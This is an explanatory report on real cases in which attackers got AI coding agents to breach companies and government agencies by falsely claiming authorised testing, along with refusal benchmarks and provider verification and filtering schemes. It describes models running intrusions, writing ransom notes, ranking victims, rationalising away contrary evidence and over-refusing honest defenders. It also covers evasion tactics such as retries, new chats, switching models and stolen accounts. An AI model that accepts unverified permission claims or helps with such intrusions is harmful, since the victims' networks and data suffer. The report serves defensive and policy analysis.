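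Gambit found the hacker's conversations with Claude in public material online. It says the hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit published these findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, when a dramatic discovery was especially useful. But Anthropic investigated the claims, banned the accounts and acknowledged that the hacker had got past Claude's safeguards. That supports Gambit's account of the misuse, though it doesn't confirm how much data the hacker took from each agency.

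The hacker claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty, a reward that an organisation offers to people who find and report flaws in its systems. When the instructions included deleting logs and command history, Claude replied, "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions".

Claude's objection was good because it compared the story with the requested work and noticed that they didn't match. The Cursor agent never does this in the reasoning quoted from its logs. But the hacker changed approach, and Claude went on to run thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic says Claude still refused some requests during the campaign.

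Gambit reports that the hacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or lacked information. OpenAI said its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules, and it had banned the accounts. Both statements could be true if ChatGPT refused openly criminal requests but answered more general technical questions. Gambit didn't know what the hacker had done with the stolen identities, if anything.

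The other set of logs is much larger. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the security research group OALABS, describes an attacker who took over a server and used it as a base. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's files before cleaning the machine, and gave them to OALABS. The files contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies. The attacker presented all the requests as part of an authorised red team exercise.

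Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who often gave Claude only vague orders and left it to find weaknesses, write attack code and collect data. Unlike the Cursor sessions, this case suggests that an agent can get a fairly unskilled person into companies' networks, although the logs contain no confirmation that the attacker made any money.

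The logs recorded nine policy violations for Claude and one for Codex. That is at most about one per hundred sessions, but it isn't a full refusal rate, partly because a model can decline in its own words without a policy violation being logged. The recovered files also included older sessions from a software developer whose copy of Claude the attacker had stolen. If OALABS counted those, violations were more frequent than that in the attacker's own sessions. The figures also don't show which model was stricter, because the attacker used Claude for almost all the hacking.

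Most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. The models often identified these requests as unlikely to be part of a red team exercise. Even so, Claude eventually ranked the victims by estimated value in a report called "Goldmine".

The stolen copy of Claude would have complicated any check on the account, because a provider that looked up the account holder could have found a real person with a history of legitimate use. The developer had used Claude for months on website design and other ordinary projects before the attacker broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026. The attacker copied the whole server two weeks later.

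Cleaning the hijacked server took away one of the attacker's bases but may not have ended the campaign. The attacker's files contained other stolen copies of Claude, which the attacker could have used elsewhere.

In a possible fifth case, a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code inside six organisations in late June 2026. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* summarises Gambit's investigation and lists an Australian energy utility among the victims. Hyrax's *Ransomware Affiliate Used Claude Code to Plan Intrusions Across Six Orgs* adds that the operator claimed to be running an authorised penetration test, and links the operator to the ransomware group TheGentlemen. Hyrax is a company blog retelling Gambit's work, so its description of the cover story is weaker evidence than the chat logs or provider reports in the other cases.

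### How the Cursor case compares

The hackers who used Cursor repeatedly said they were conducting legitimate security tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026). That wording is closer than Gambit's word "simulation" to the stories in the other cases.

| Case | Who detected it | How much the AI did by itself | Claim of legitimate work | Extortion |
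|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, April and May 2026 | Gambit, through an open server | Carried out tasks that the hackers set and corrected | Yes, a test or simulation | Aurora demands ransoms, but the outcome is unknown for most companies in the chats |
| Data theft with Claude Code, summer 2025 | Anthropic | Helped choose methods and data, and wrote ransom notes | Yes, testing under support contracts | Demands made, payments not reported |
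| Chinese espionage, September 2025 | Anthropic | An estimated 80 to 90 per cent of tactical work | Yes, defensive testing for security firms | None reported |
| Mexican agencies, December 2025 | Gambit, through conversations found online | Ran thousands of commands and suggested targets | Yes, a bug bounty | None reported |
| Fourteen companies, early 2026 | The owner of a hijacked server | Did most of the technical work from vague orders | Yes, an authorised red team exercise | Attacker sought ways to profit, no payment confirmed |

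The Cursor agent was probably less autonomous than the AI in the Chinese campaign, but the table isn't a reliable way to rank all five cases. The other investigations have no figure comparable to Anthropic's percentage, and a short order in the Cursor logs might have led to as much unattended work as a vague order in the OALABS logs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases up to August, reports that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Greater AI autonomy therefore doesn't necessarily mean greater harm. An autonomous agent can attack more organisations at lower cost, but the damage also depends on which organisations are attacked and what the attacker does with the access.

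Anthropic detected two campaigns that used Claude Code, where it can connect a customer's sessions without relying on Cursor. But outsiders were the first to publicise the Mexican and OALABS cases, which also involved Anthropic's own services. Evidently, a provider with direct access to an account doesn't always stop an attacker early.

Claude objected to hiding evidence in the Mexico case, and both Claude and Codex objected to making money from stolen data in the OALABS sessions. These requests clashed with the cover story. The Cursor hackers, however, ran the ransomware themselves, and no published account describes them asking the agent to write a ransom demand. This may have kept some of the clearest evidence of crime from the agent, which could partly explain why it refused so little. Such evidence still wouldn't have guaranteed a refusal, since Claude wrote ransom notes for the extortionist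 in 2025.

### Similar claims in other tools

The same kind of story worked in Claude Code, which doesn't use Cursor's standing instructions or software, so a weakness specific to Cursor can't explain all five cases. Claude alone isn't a sufficient explanation either, although it appears in every row of the table.

In an August 2026 study, Cisco Talos, a research group at the networking company Cisco, examined records that attackers had left on computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, Google's model. It found the same weakness across models and products. Attackers falsely claimed to own the equipment they were targeting, or said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, and the models often accepted these claims without evidence.

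One of Talos's examples, which involved bulk email, closely resembles the Cursor agent's faulty reasoning. The operator wanted to email tens of millions of addresses about a social media service called Tubely. The AI objected that people in one of the datasets had never signed up for the service and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed that Tubely had once had about 50 million users.

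The AI reversed its judgement and concluded that the recipients were Tubely users. It suggested that the dataset names, which pointed to other companies, were only internal labels. The operator hadn't offered that explanation, and other details in the files contradicted it. The AI went further than the Cursor agent by inventing a reason to dismiss the evidence against the user's claim.

Talos also found models that resisted. When asked to test one company's systems, a model warned that doing so without authorisation would break American computer crime law, and asked for a link to a bug bounty programme or a written scope. In another conversation, the model agreed to check for certain weaknesses without changing anything, but refused to alter a live system. In other cases, just repeating that the work was for a bug bounty was sometimes enough to get help.

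These different responses suggest that the models had some concept of permission. They could explain why it mattered and what evidence would help, but they didn't apply that standard consistently. Refusals also did little to stop attackers who had an alternative. One hacker who met resistance switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work.

Refusing every such request would have stopped honest researchers too. Talos found one workspace built around a real private bug bounty programme. Its instructions listed which systems were in and out of scope, and the researcher used AI to prepare more than 40 findings. Talos considered the work legitimate.

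In other cases, Talos couldn't determine whether the user had a client or had made one up to get the model's help, even though its researchers had time to study entire projects. A coding agent has to respond during the conversation. Talos's Nick Biasini said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the models were "in a tough spot" because they had to support people who do security testing for a living.

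Even a real bounty doesn't prove good faith. Anthropic's September report describes a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who broke into and extorted two companies, and who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. If the claim was true, the companies paid a criminal through programmes meant for honest researchers.

The recurring stories are good evidence that AI systems trust unsupported claims of permission too much. As in the Cursor case, they are weaker evidence that the claims caused each attack to succeed, because none of these investigations repeated the same requests without the claim.

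### Why known cases are a poor sample

Investigators usually learn about this kind of misuse because an attacker was careless or a provider published a case. The Cursor, Mexican and OALABS investigations and Talos's study all depended on logs that the attackers had failed to protect. Attackers who protect their logs better could be more skilled, use different cover stories or run models on their own computers.

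An attacker who gives up after a refusal is particularly unlikely to appear in these reports, so they can't be used to work out how often a cover story succeeds. Suppose 1,000 people make false claims to an AI and it stops 900 of them, a success rate of 10 per cent for the cover story. If five of the remaining 100 leave their logs online, investigators will find five cases in which the cover story appeared to work. They could find the same five if only 100 people had tried and the AI had stopped none, a success rate of 100 per cent.

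Chat logs contain refusals, including several in the cases above, but most come from campaigns that continued afterwards. The logs therefore show how attackers got past a refusal more often than they show a refusal ending an attack. An accurate success rate would have to include people who tried once and left.

Providers can see many of those failed attempts, but their published cases are also selective. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel examples for its September report and that they "aren't typical misuse". A company may also prefer to describe attacks it stopped, or hold back cases still under investigation.

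*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the users (560) had asked for help developing malware. Only 54, or 6.5 per cent, had used Claude to move between machines inside a network, which was part of the work in the Cursor case. The cases best known from news reports, in which AI agents move through companies' systems, may therefore be unusual.

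Guru and colleagues included only accounts that Anthropic had detected and banned, and for which it had enough detail to classify the activity, so their sample would miss anyone whose cover story also fooled Anthropic's monitoring. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may account for some of the increase.

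A company can miss serious incidents even in records of its own tests. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests of Claude's hacking abilities and identified three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic had good reason to examine these records, whereas a provider looking for criminals has to search among ordinary customers' conversations.

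The large number of Claude cases doesn't show that Claude is easier to deceive than its competitors. Anthropic publishes detailed accounts of misuse, which makes cases involving its models more visible. Claude Code was also popular with attackers, and a widely used tool will appear in more investigations even if it refuses as often as the others. To compare the models fairly, researchers would need to know how many people made similar requests to each one and what happened to those requests.

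The attacker in the OALABS case used Claude Opus 4.5, and the Cursor hackers used Sonnet 4.5, both older models released in 2025. In the hacking cases in its September 2026 report, Anthropic found attackers using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but none using its more capable Fable or Mythos models. The newer models' safeguards may have stopped such attackers, or the attackers may have had less access to those models or hidden their use better.

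## What controlled tests show about stated purpose and refusals

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind Cursor's agent in the recovered sessions, refused almost every plainly malicious coding request in Anthropic's tests. It did much worse when the request looked harmless and only the files involved showed the harm. Researchers have also found that AI models refuse requests from honest defenders, and that some did so more often when the defenders said their work was authorised. None of these tests recreates the hackers' approach of sending ordinary-looking requests with a false explanation for weeks.

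### Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5

AI companies report their tests of new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which the model received 150 malicious coding requests that Anthropic's rules forbid. The model had no extra safeguards, and its coding tools would have let it carry out the requests. It failed on 2, a score of 98.7 per cent. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, scored 89.3 per cent, or about 16 failures.

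Anthropic also tested the model in Claude Code with three kinds of request. Overt requests had an obviously harmful aim, such as writing a program that encrypts files and demands payment. In covert requests, the user asked for something ordinary, such as better error handling, in a file that contained malicious code. Dual-use requests involved similar files but had a defensive purpose, such as reporting on how malware behaves, and the model was supposed to help with these.

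Anthropic ran these tests with and without two protections that it uses in Claude Code. One is a set of standing instructions on recognising defensive work and not improving malicious code. The other reminds the model, when it reads a file, to consider whether the file is malicious.

| Type of request | Correct response | Sonnet 4, unprotected | Sonnet 4.5, unprotected | Sonnet 4.5, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
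| Overt | Refuse | 80.0% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Covert | Refuse | 77.0% | 52.4% | 96.3% |
| Dual-use | Help | 54.3% | 87.0% | 91.6% |

Without the protections, Sonnet 4.5 refused overt requests more often than Sonnet 4 did but missed nearly half of the covert ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, called the gain on overt requests "suspiciously strong". Anthropic attributes the model's score on the 150 requests to better safety training. Sonnet 4.5 also became far more helpful with dual-use requests, so it may have become less suspicious of any request that didn't sound harmful.

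The covert test is the closest of the three to the Cursor case, because the model had to notice the harm from the material it was working on. But the hackers gave a false explanation for their requests, while the user in the test gave none. The test was also about malicious code in files, so we can't use its scores to predict how the model would respond to signs that a network belonged to a real company.

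It's also unclear which column better describes the agent the hackers used, because the two protections are part of Claude Code and Cursor writes its own standing instructions for its agent. If Cursor's instructions included no similar protections in the spring, the unprotected score is the better guide.

Anthropic's description of these coding tests does not mention long sessions or repeated attempts. Anthropic did test longer conversations, of up to 15 turns, on eight other subjects, including biological weapons and romance scams but not hacking. It generated ten conversations for each of these test cases because the model's answers could vary. In a few conversations about a design file that showed signs of being for a firearm, the model gave some general help before it recognised the problem and refused.

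Another set of tests in the system card is more relevant to the hackers' story. Anthropic measured the model's hacking skill with capture-the-flag challenges, in which players attack practice systems or solve other security puzzles. The model had standard penetration-testing tools and basic instructions about its goal. Some challenges involved reconnaissance and breaking into several connected machines. Anthropic watched for refusals and found that they did not reduce the model's performance.

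Sonnet 4.5 would therefore attack a network in a genuine exercise. The hackers claimed that their victims' networks were also part of an exercise. A model that accepted this claim would probably have acted the same way, however well it had been trained to refuse obvious crimes.

### Scores for newer models

Anthropic now uses a different set of requests, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The set has 61 harmful requests, such as writing malware and building software to monitor people without their consent, and 61 permitted ones. Anthropic ran each request ten times in Claude Code, with its standing instructions but without other safeguards, for 1,220 tests in total.

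Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3 per cent of the harmful requests and helped with 98.4 per cent of the permitted ones. Opus 5, released in July, refused fewer of the harmful requests (83.6 per cent) but helped with more of the permitted ones (99.7 per cent).

In an October summary of its newer models, Anthropic (2026) reported refusal rates of 81.0 per cent for Opus 5.5, 84.3 per cent for Haiku 5.5 and 85.2 per cent for Sonnet 5.5. It listed Mythos 5.1 at 88.5 per cent, slightly below its September figure. Anthropic had warned in the September card that updates to the test can change earlier models' scores.

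These scores are lower than Sonnet 4.5's 98.7 per cent, but they come from a different set of requests that may be harder, so they don't show that the newer models are easier to misuse. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same generation as Sonnet 4.5, refused only 66.6 per cent of the harmful requests in the newer set. That could reflect a harder set, but Haiku 4.5 may also have been less strict than Sonnet 4.5.

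More capable models don't always refuse more harmful requests. Opus 5.5 is more capable than Haiku 5.5 but refused slightly fewer. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests that it should have accepted.

### Defenders whom models refused

Network defenders have to discuss the same malware and weaknesses as attackers do. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. All the requests had a legitimate purpose. Each conversation was a single request and a reply from one of three models released in 2024.

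The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2 per cent and Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 per cent. The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malware, but none about analysing logs.

The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of the rest. Campbell and colleagues tested how well different features of a request predicted refusal, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Attack-related words and mentions of authorisation together scored only 0.572, too low for the words alone to explain the refusals, while a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have reacted to how closely a request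 resembled a harmful one.

The models refused 21.8 per cent of defenders' requests that included phrases such as "authorized" or "blue team", the usual name for defenders in an exercise, compared with 11.6 per cent of other requests. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the phrases may have marked the subject as sensitive, or that the models may have learned to associate claims of permission with people trying to trick them.

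This finding rests on few cases. The two rates average out at 12.2 per cent only if about 6 per cent of the requests, or roughly 140, mentioned authorisation. The models refused about 30 of those. Campbell and colleagues also report that the models refused 50 per cent of requests that contained both an attack-related word and a mention of authorisation. A similar calculation shows that there were only about ten such requests, far too few to support a general conclusion.

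The requests that mentioned authorisation may also have been riskier in other ways. To check this, Campbell and colleagues had the mentions removed while keeping the technical task the same, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. This is better evidence that the phrases themselves mattered. But the researchers describe rewording requests that the models had already refused. Because models' answers vary, some of those requests might have succeeded on a second try without any change, and the paper doesn't report testing this.

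The automatic method for detecting refusals also overcounted them. In a sample of 200 replies, it classed 50 per cent as refusals, while human reviewers classed 35 per cent as refusals. It counted vague, general advice as a refusal. The true refusal rates are therefore probably lower, although the differences between groups may still be real.

The result seems to conflict with Gambit's view that the false test claim helped the hackers. The older models may have been more suspicious of such claims than Sonnet 4.5. The students also asked single questions, while the hackers gave tasks to an agent. But both findings could be right even for the same model, because a claim of permission might make a refusal more likely on any one attempt while a user who keeps starting new chats eventually gets the model to comply.

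When the students mentioned authorisation, the models helped 78 per cent of the time. The models could not check whether the students were telling the truth, so a criminal who sent the same messages would presumably have got similar results. A model can therefore wrongly refuse some honest users and still help dishonest ones who claim to be authorised.

Wrongful refusals remain a problem with some of the newest models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the evaluation company Vals AI, which reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 per cent of questions about biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer wrongful refusals, but they still block more defensive coding work than Opus 5's. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it is better at hacking, and in September the company planned to relax the limits for verified security professionals.

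### Claims that the model cannot check

The students' claims of permission were true. To see how models handle doubtful claims, Anthropic ran an automated audit with about 4,100 sessions for each model. In these sessions, one AI model invented situations for the model being tested, and another scored the results.

One score measures how readily a model treats a claim of permission as verified when it cannot check the claim, and then does something it would otherwise refuse. Mythos 5.1 did this somewhat more than Opus 5 and about as much as the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic called the increase over Opus 5 worrying.

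The score doesn't show how often false claims succeed, because it is an average over all the sessions, including many in which permission may never have come up. Anthropic therefore uses it mainly to compare models. Mythos 5 was both the judge and one of the investigators, and it might miss any weakness it shares with Mythos 5.1.

Another score covers seriously harmful actions that a model takes after deciding that its situation isn't real. The Cursor agent reasoned very similarly when it concluded that the attack was legal because it was in a test environment. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were significantly less likely than Mythos 5 to cause harm in this way. Anthropic also checks whether a model reaches whatever conclusion suits its task, and warns that a model could persuade itself that part of its surroundings is simulated and then stop being careful.

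The audit results in the September card don't include Sonnet 4.5, so they don't measure how often it made such mistakes. But they show that Anthropic still considered unsupported claims of permission a problem nearly a year after releasing that model.

Anthropic's policy experts found related weaknesses when they read longer conversations with Mythos 5.1. The model sometimes helped before it had established what the user intended, or agreed to requests it had already refused. It also seemed somewhat more easily swayed than Mythos 5 by explanations that made a harmful request sound legitimate. These conversations covered subjects such as violent extremism and influence operations, and the experts didn't find the problems everywhere, so they may not apply equally to hacking.

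### Why high scores didn't prevent the attacks

Much of what the hackers asked for may not have counted as harmful in Anthropic's tests. The permitted requests in the 2026 set include running network reconnaissance tools, testing websites for weaknesses and analysing the results of a penetration test. The hackers' order to find out what rights a user had would probably be permitted too. A model could refuse every harmful request in the set, help with every permitted one, and still do much of the work recorded in the logs.

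The harm in the Cursor case came from whose network the hackers were targeting and what they planned to do next. A test that scores each request separately doesn't capture this well.

Average scores are also a poor guide to whether a user who keeps trying will get help. Mythos 5.1's refusal rate of 90.3 per cent could mean that it always accepted the same 6 or so of the 61 harmful requests, or that it accepted each of them about one time in ten. In the second case, a user who made the same request ten times would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting help. Anthropic ran every request ten times, so publishing the results for each request would show which explanation is closer.

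Persistence can sometimes get past even stronger safeguards. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive task when nobody tried to evade them, but a persistent automated attacker succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time. In the same report, the success rate against the older Opus 4.8 was 56.6 per cent.

The hackers also worked under conditions that Anthropic's tests cover less thoroughly. They probably wrote to the agent in Russian, and some of their exchanges were unusually long. Anthropic says that most sessions in its audit are in English and that its coverage of very long sessions is limited. Its broader test of harmful requests includes Russian but uses single messages.

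Anthropic ran its coding tests without the monitoring that might lead it to close a customer's account, so the scores could understate how well the complete product prevents misuse. A refusal in a test also counts as a success even if a real user would immediately try again, and a harmful answer counts as a failure even if it would be useless to a criminal.

Despite these limits, researchers can use the tests to answer questions that they can't answer from the hackers' logs. They know how many requests they sent, so they can calculate a refusal rate. They also record refusals that would have led a real user to give up, and they can change one part of a request to see whether it affects the answer.

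A better test of Gambit's explanation would give Sonnet 4.5 the same series of orders in a realistic copy of a company's network, with the user claiming to have permission in some runs and giving no reason in others. Researchers could also vary how strongly the files in the network contradicted that claim, and let the user start again after a refusal. Even this experiment would not easily reproduce the behavior of people who had more than six weeks to learn what the agent would accept, and who could do the work themselves when it refused.

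## Checks that do not rely on the user's word

Anthropic and OpenAI now let security professionals apply for permission to do work that their models would otherwise block. The companies check an applicant's identity and credentials first, so a user's claims in a chat matter less. Both also screen requests automatically, and Anthropic keeps records of approved users' work to look for misuse over time. These measures might have hindered the Aurora hackers, but only some of them apply to people who use a model through Cursor.

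### Verifying security professionals

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and building attack tools, and only organisations can get it. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

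Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs outside evidence of its work, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work, such as a client reference. Anthropic says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A criminal could fake some of this evidence, but that would take much more effort than typing a false claim into Cursor.

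A company's own red team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The Cursor agent's reasoning left out this consent from the owner. But the team gives this assurance when it applies to the programme, and Anthropic's rules don't require it to submit the owner's agreement for each network. An approved tester could still attack a stranger's network, so the programme relies to some extent on people's word, although those people have verified names and something to lose.

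OpenAI calls its equivalent Trusted Access for Cyber. It began in February with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and is now part of OpenAI's Daybreak product. The Blue tier covers defensive work, and the Red tier covers advanced security assessments. Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, they go through a government ID check and need a physical security key to keep their access.

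A Cursor customer's access to verification depends partly on whose model they pick. Anthropic offers its two lower tiers through other companies' products if the product's maker takes part. According to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, Cursor takes part, but only for organisations on its Enterprise plan. The customer applies to Anthropic, which decides. Cursor lists Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 for this, all older than the models in Anthropic's October rules. A reply on Cursor's forum, under *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, confirms that people on individual plans can't join.

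OpenAI bars approved users from reselling their access, building it into another product or extending it to outside customers. It says approval works in its own products, through its programming interface and on Amazon's Bedrock service, but doesn't mention Cursor. Partners including CrowdStrike and Sophos can bring OpenAI's cybersecurity models into their own services under a separate programme, according to Cyber Daily.

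Identity checks alone wouldn't have stopped the hackers, because they didn't need special access. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the work for what was presumably an ordinary Cursor account. Verification only helps if the provider also blocks the riskier work for unverified users, whatever reason they give. Under such a rule, the hackers would have gained nothing by opening a new chat and repeating their false claim that the work was a test.

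Criminals could still take over a verified account. The attacker in the OALABS case used a copy of Claude stolen from a developer, and one stolen from an approved testing firm would be more valuable because it would have fewer safeguards. OpenAI tries to prevent this by requiring a login that can't be copied off the physical key. Programs can reach Anthropic's models using passwords called API keys. Anthropic's lowest tier accepts only those that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it won't accept any. These measures protect the login, but they may not help if an intruder controls a tester's computer after the tester has signed in.

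The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI removed access from some individual accounts after correcting a fault in its verification process, and asked their owners to apply again. It described the fault only as a technical issue, so outsiders can't tell whether the fault let in anyone unsuitable. Even a perfect identity check would pass a criminal who gave their real name and had a genuine record of finding security flaws.

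Much of the burden falls on independent penetration testers, because Anthropic and OpenAI offer their tiers for attack work only to organisations. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications within two weeks but says reviews are taking longer because of high demand. OpenAI's programme isn't available in every region.

### Screening requests automatically

In mid-2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided the work its filters block into two groups. The first, which includes developing ransomware and extracting data on a large scale, has almost no legitimate use and stays blocked even for verified users. The second is dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building attack tools, which Anthropic can unblock for verified defenders.

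This screening applies to Cursor customers on any plan who pick a model it covers, because Anthropic's own systems block the requests. According to a forum reply under *Request blocked by Anthropic*, Cursor only passes the requests on and can't change the filter's decision.

Nothing published shows that the screening covered Sonnet 4.5 in the spring. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 6 April, two days before the first recovered chat, that Anthropic was still introducing the new protections. Cursor says they apply to the latest generations of Opus, and according to the forum reply, they are noticeably stricter on Opus 4.7 than on Opus 4.6. A hacker could therefore avoid some of the screening by choosing an older or smaller model.

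A filter on the hackers' sessions could have checked the agent's commands before they ran, even if the agent believed it was working in a test environment. Taking over accounts would probably have counted as dual-use work. A routine command, such as one to check a user's permissions, might have passed. The hackers ran the ransomware themselves, so a filter for ransomware code might have had nothing to block.

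According to the forum reply, Anthropic's filter checks the whole chat and the project's code, so it can detect a pattern in requests that look harmless separately. Starting a new chat removes much of that evidence. PiunikaWeb describes honest security researchers who also had to start over, because something earlier in the conversation caused even their simplest follow-up messages to trigger a block.

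The forum reply also suggests switching to another model, such as the older Opus 4.6 or one from another company. That is reasonable advice for a programmer whose project the filter has wrongly flagged, but a criminal could follow it just as easily.

### How many alarms would be false

Criminals probably account for a small share of the security work that people do with AI, so even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose that one security session in 1,000 is criminal, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. These are invented numbers, for illustration only. In 100,000 sessions they give this result:

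| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sessions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest sessions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All sessions | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged sessions, about 9 per cent, are criminal. A provider that blocked every flagged session would interrupt more than ten legitimate sessions for every criminal one.

Even if the filter caught all 100 criminal sessions, they would still make up only about 9 per cent of those flagged. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of honest sessions, it would flag about 100 of them along with the 95 criminal ones, and nearly half of the alarms would be correct.

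Penetration testers are among the honest users most likely to set off the filter, so exempting verified testers from some blocks would also leave fewer false alarms among the remaining users.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the provider does next. Ending a chat wastes some of an honest user's time, while closing their account could stop them working. Employees could review each case before closing an account, but in this example they would have to look through 1,094 sessions to find 95 criminal ones.

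The average also doesn't show how unevenly false alarms are spread among users. In the Cursor forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a customer who develops security software complained that Opus 4.8 had become almost unusable because the filter blocked most prompts. When the customer applied to Anthropic for verification, Anthropic sent them back to Cursor. Cursor replied that it was still working on the option and would offer it to Enterprise customers first.

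### Linking sessions and accounts

A provider that links a customer's sessions can wait for several warning signs before acting. Suppose an honest user has 28 sessions, the number Gambit reviewed, and each has a hypothetical 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the alarms were independent, the user would have about a 25 per cent chance of at least one but only a 0.3 per cent chance of three or more. A criminal with as many sessions, each with a 95 per cent chance of being flagged, would almost certainly trigger at least three alarms.

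In practice, alarms aren't independent, because a penetration tester who does similar work every day may set off the filter every day. So a reviewer would also need to know who the customer was. Linked records could have shown how many unrelated companies the hackers were targeting.

Anthropic commits most clearly to this kind of monitoring for people who have already identified themselves. An earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* requires members to let the company retain their data so that it can "monitor for harmful cyber misuse in the program and detect bad actors". By default, the programme also requires human review of automated safety flags. Anthropic bans accounts outside the programme too, but neither its rules nor OpenAI's state whether a refusal in one session affects how the company treats the next one.

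Verification could also fill a gap in what Anthropic knows about Cursor's customers. Users who join the programme through another company's product must link their profile there to an Anthropic account, which could help Anthropic recognise that their sessions belong to one customer. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* lists easier and more accurate tracking of users' activity among the expected benefits of Anthropic's identity checks. The analyst Litan, speaking to IT Brew (2025) about OpenAI's earlier checks on organisations, argued that preventing misuse also requires profiling users.

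Hackers can make their requests harder to link by spreading their work across several accounts or companies. They can also buy access from an illegal reseller, whose account may mix requests from many people. Closing that account would cut off all of them, but the provider might not learn who they were, and they could move to another reseller.

To link sessions, a company has to keep some record of them, which can put customers' privacy at risk. Penetration testers' chats may describe weaknesses their clients haven't yet fixed, and a client may not want another company to store that information. Anthropic's early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic doesn't keep their conversations. Anthropic has since made some exceptions and plans to let eligible organisations store the data on cloud systems they control.

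Cursor's Privacy Mode doesn't cover requests sent to a model with the verified setting switched on. An honest tester therefore gives up some privacy for fewer blocks, while a hacker who never applies for verification can leave Privacy Mode on.

### Attackers who switch to open models

All these checks work only if a company controls access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers it learned in training, and run it on a private computer. The developer then can't ask users for identification, screen their requests or close their accounts. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from people who would misuse them.

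Open models aren't far behind closed ones at hacking. On 16 October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight models*. The best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had estimated four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

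Open models also have weak safeguards. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in its test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

One of AISI's tests resembles the work in the Cursor case. The model starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and tries to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released about seven months after Sonnet 4.5, didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5.2, another open model, released in June, got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had shut them out in April, the hackers might have had to wait only about two months for an open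 model that could do similar work. This is a rough guess, because AISI reported results for only two open models and the simulated network had no defenders.

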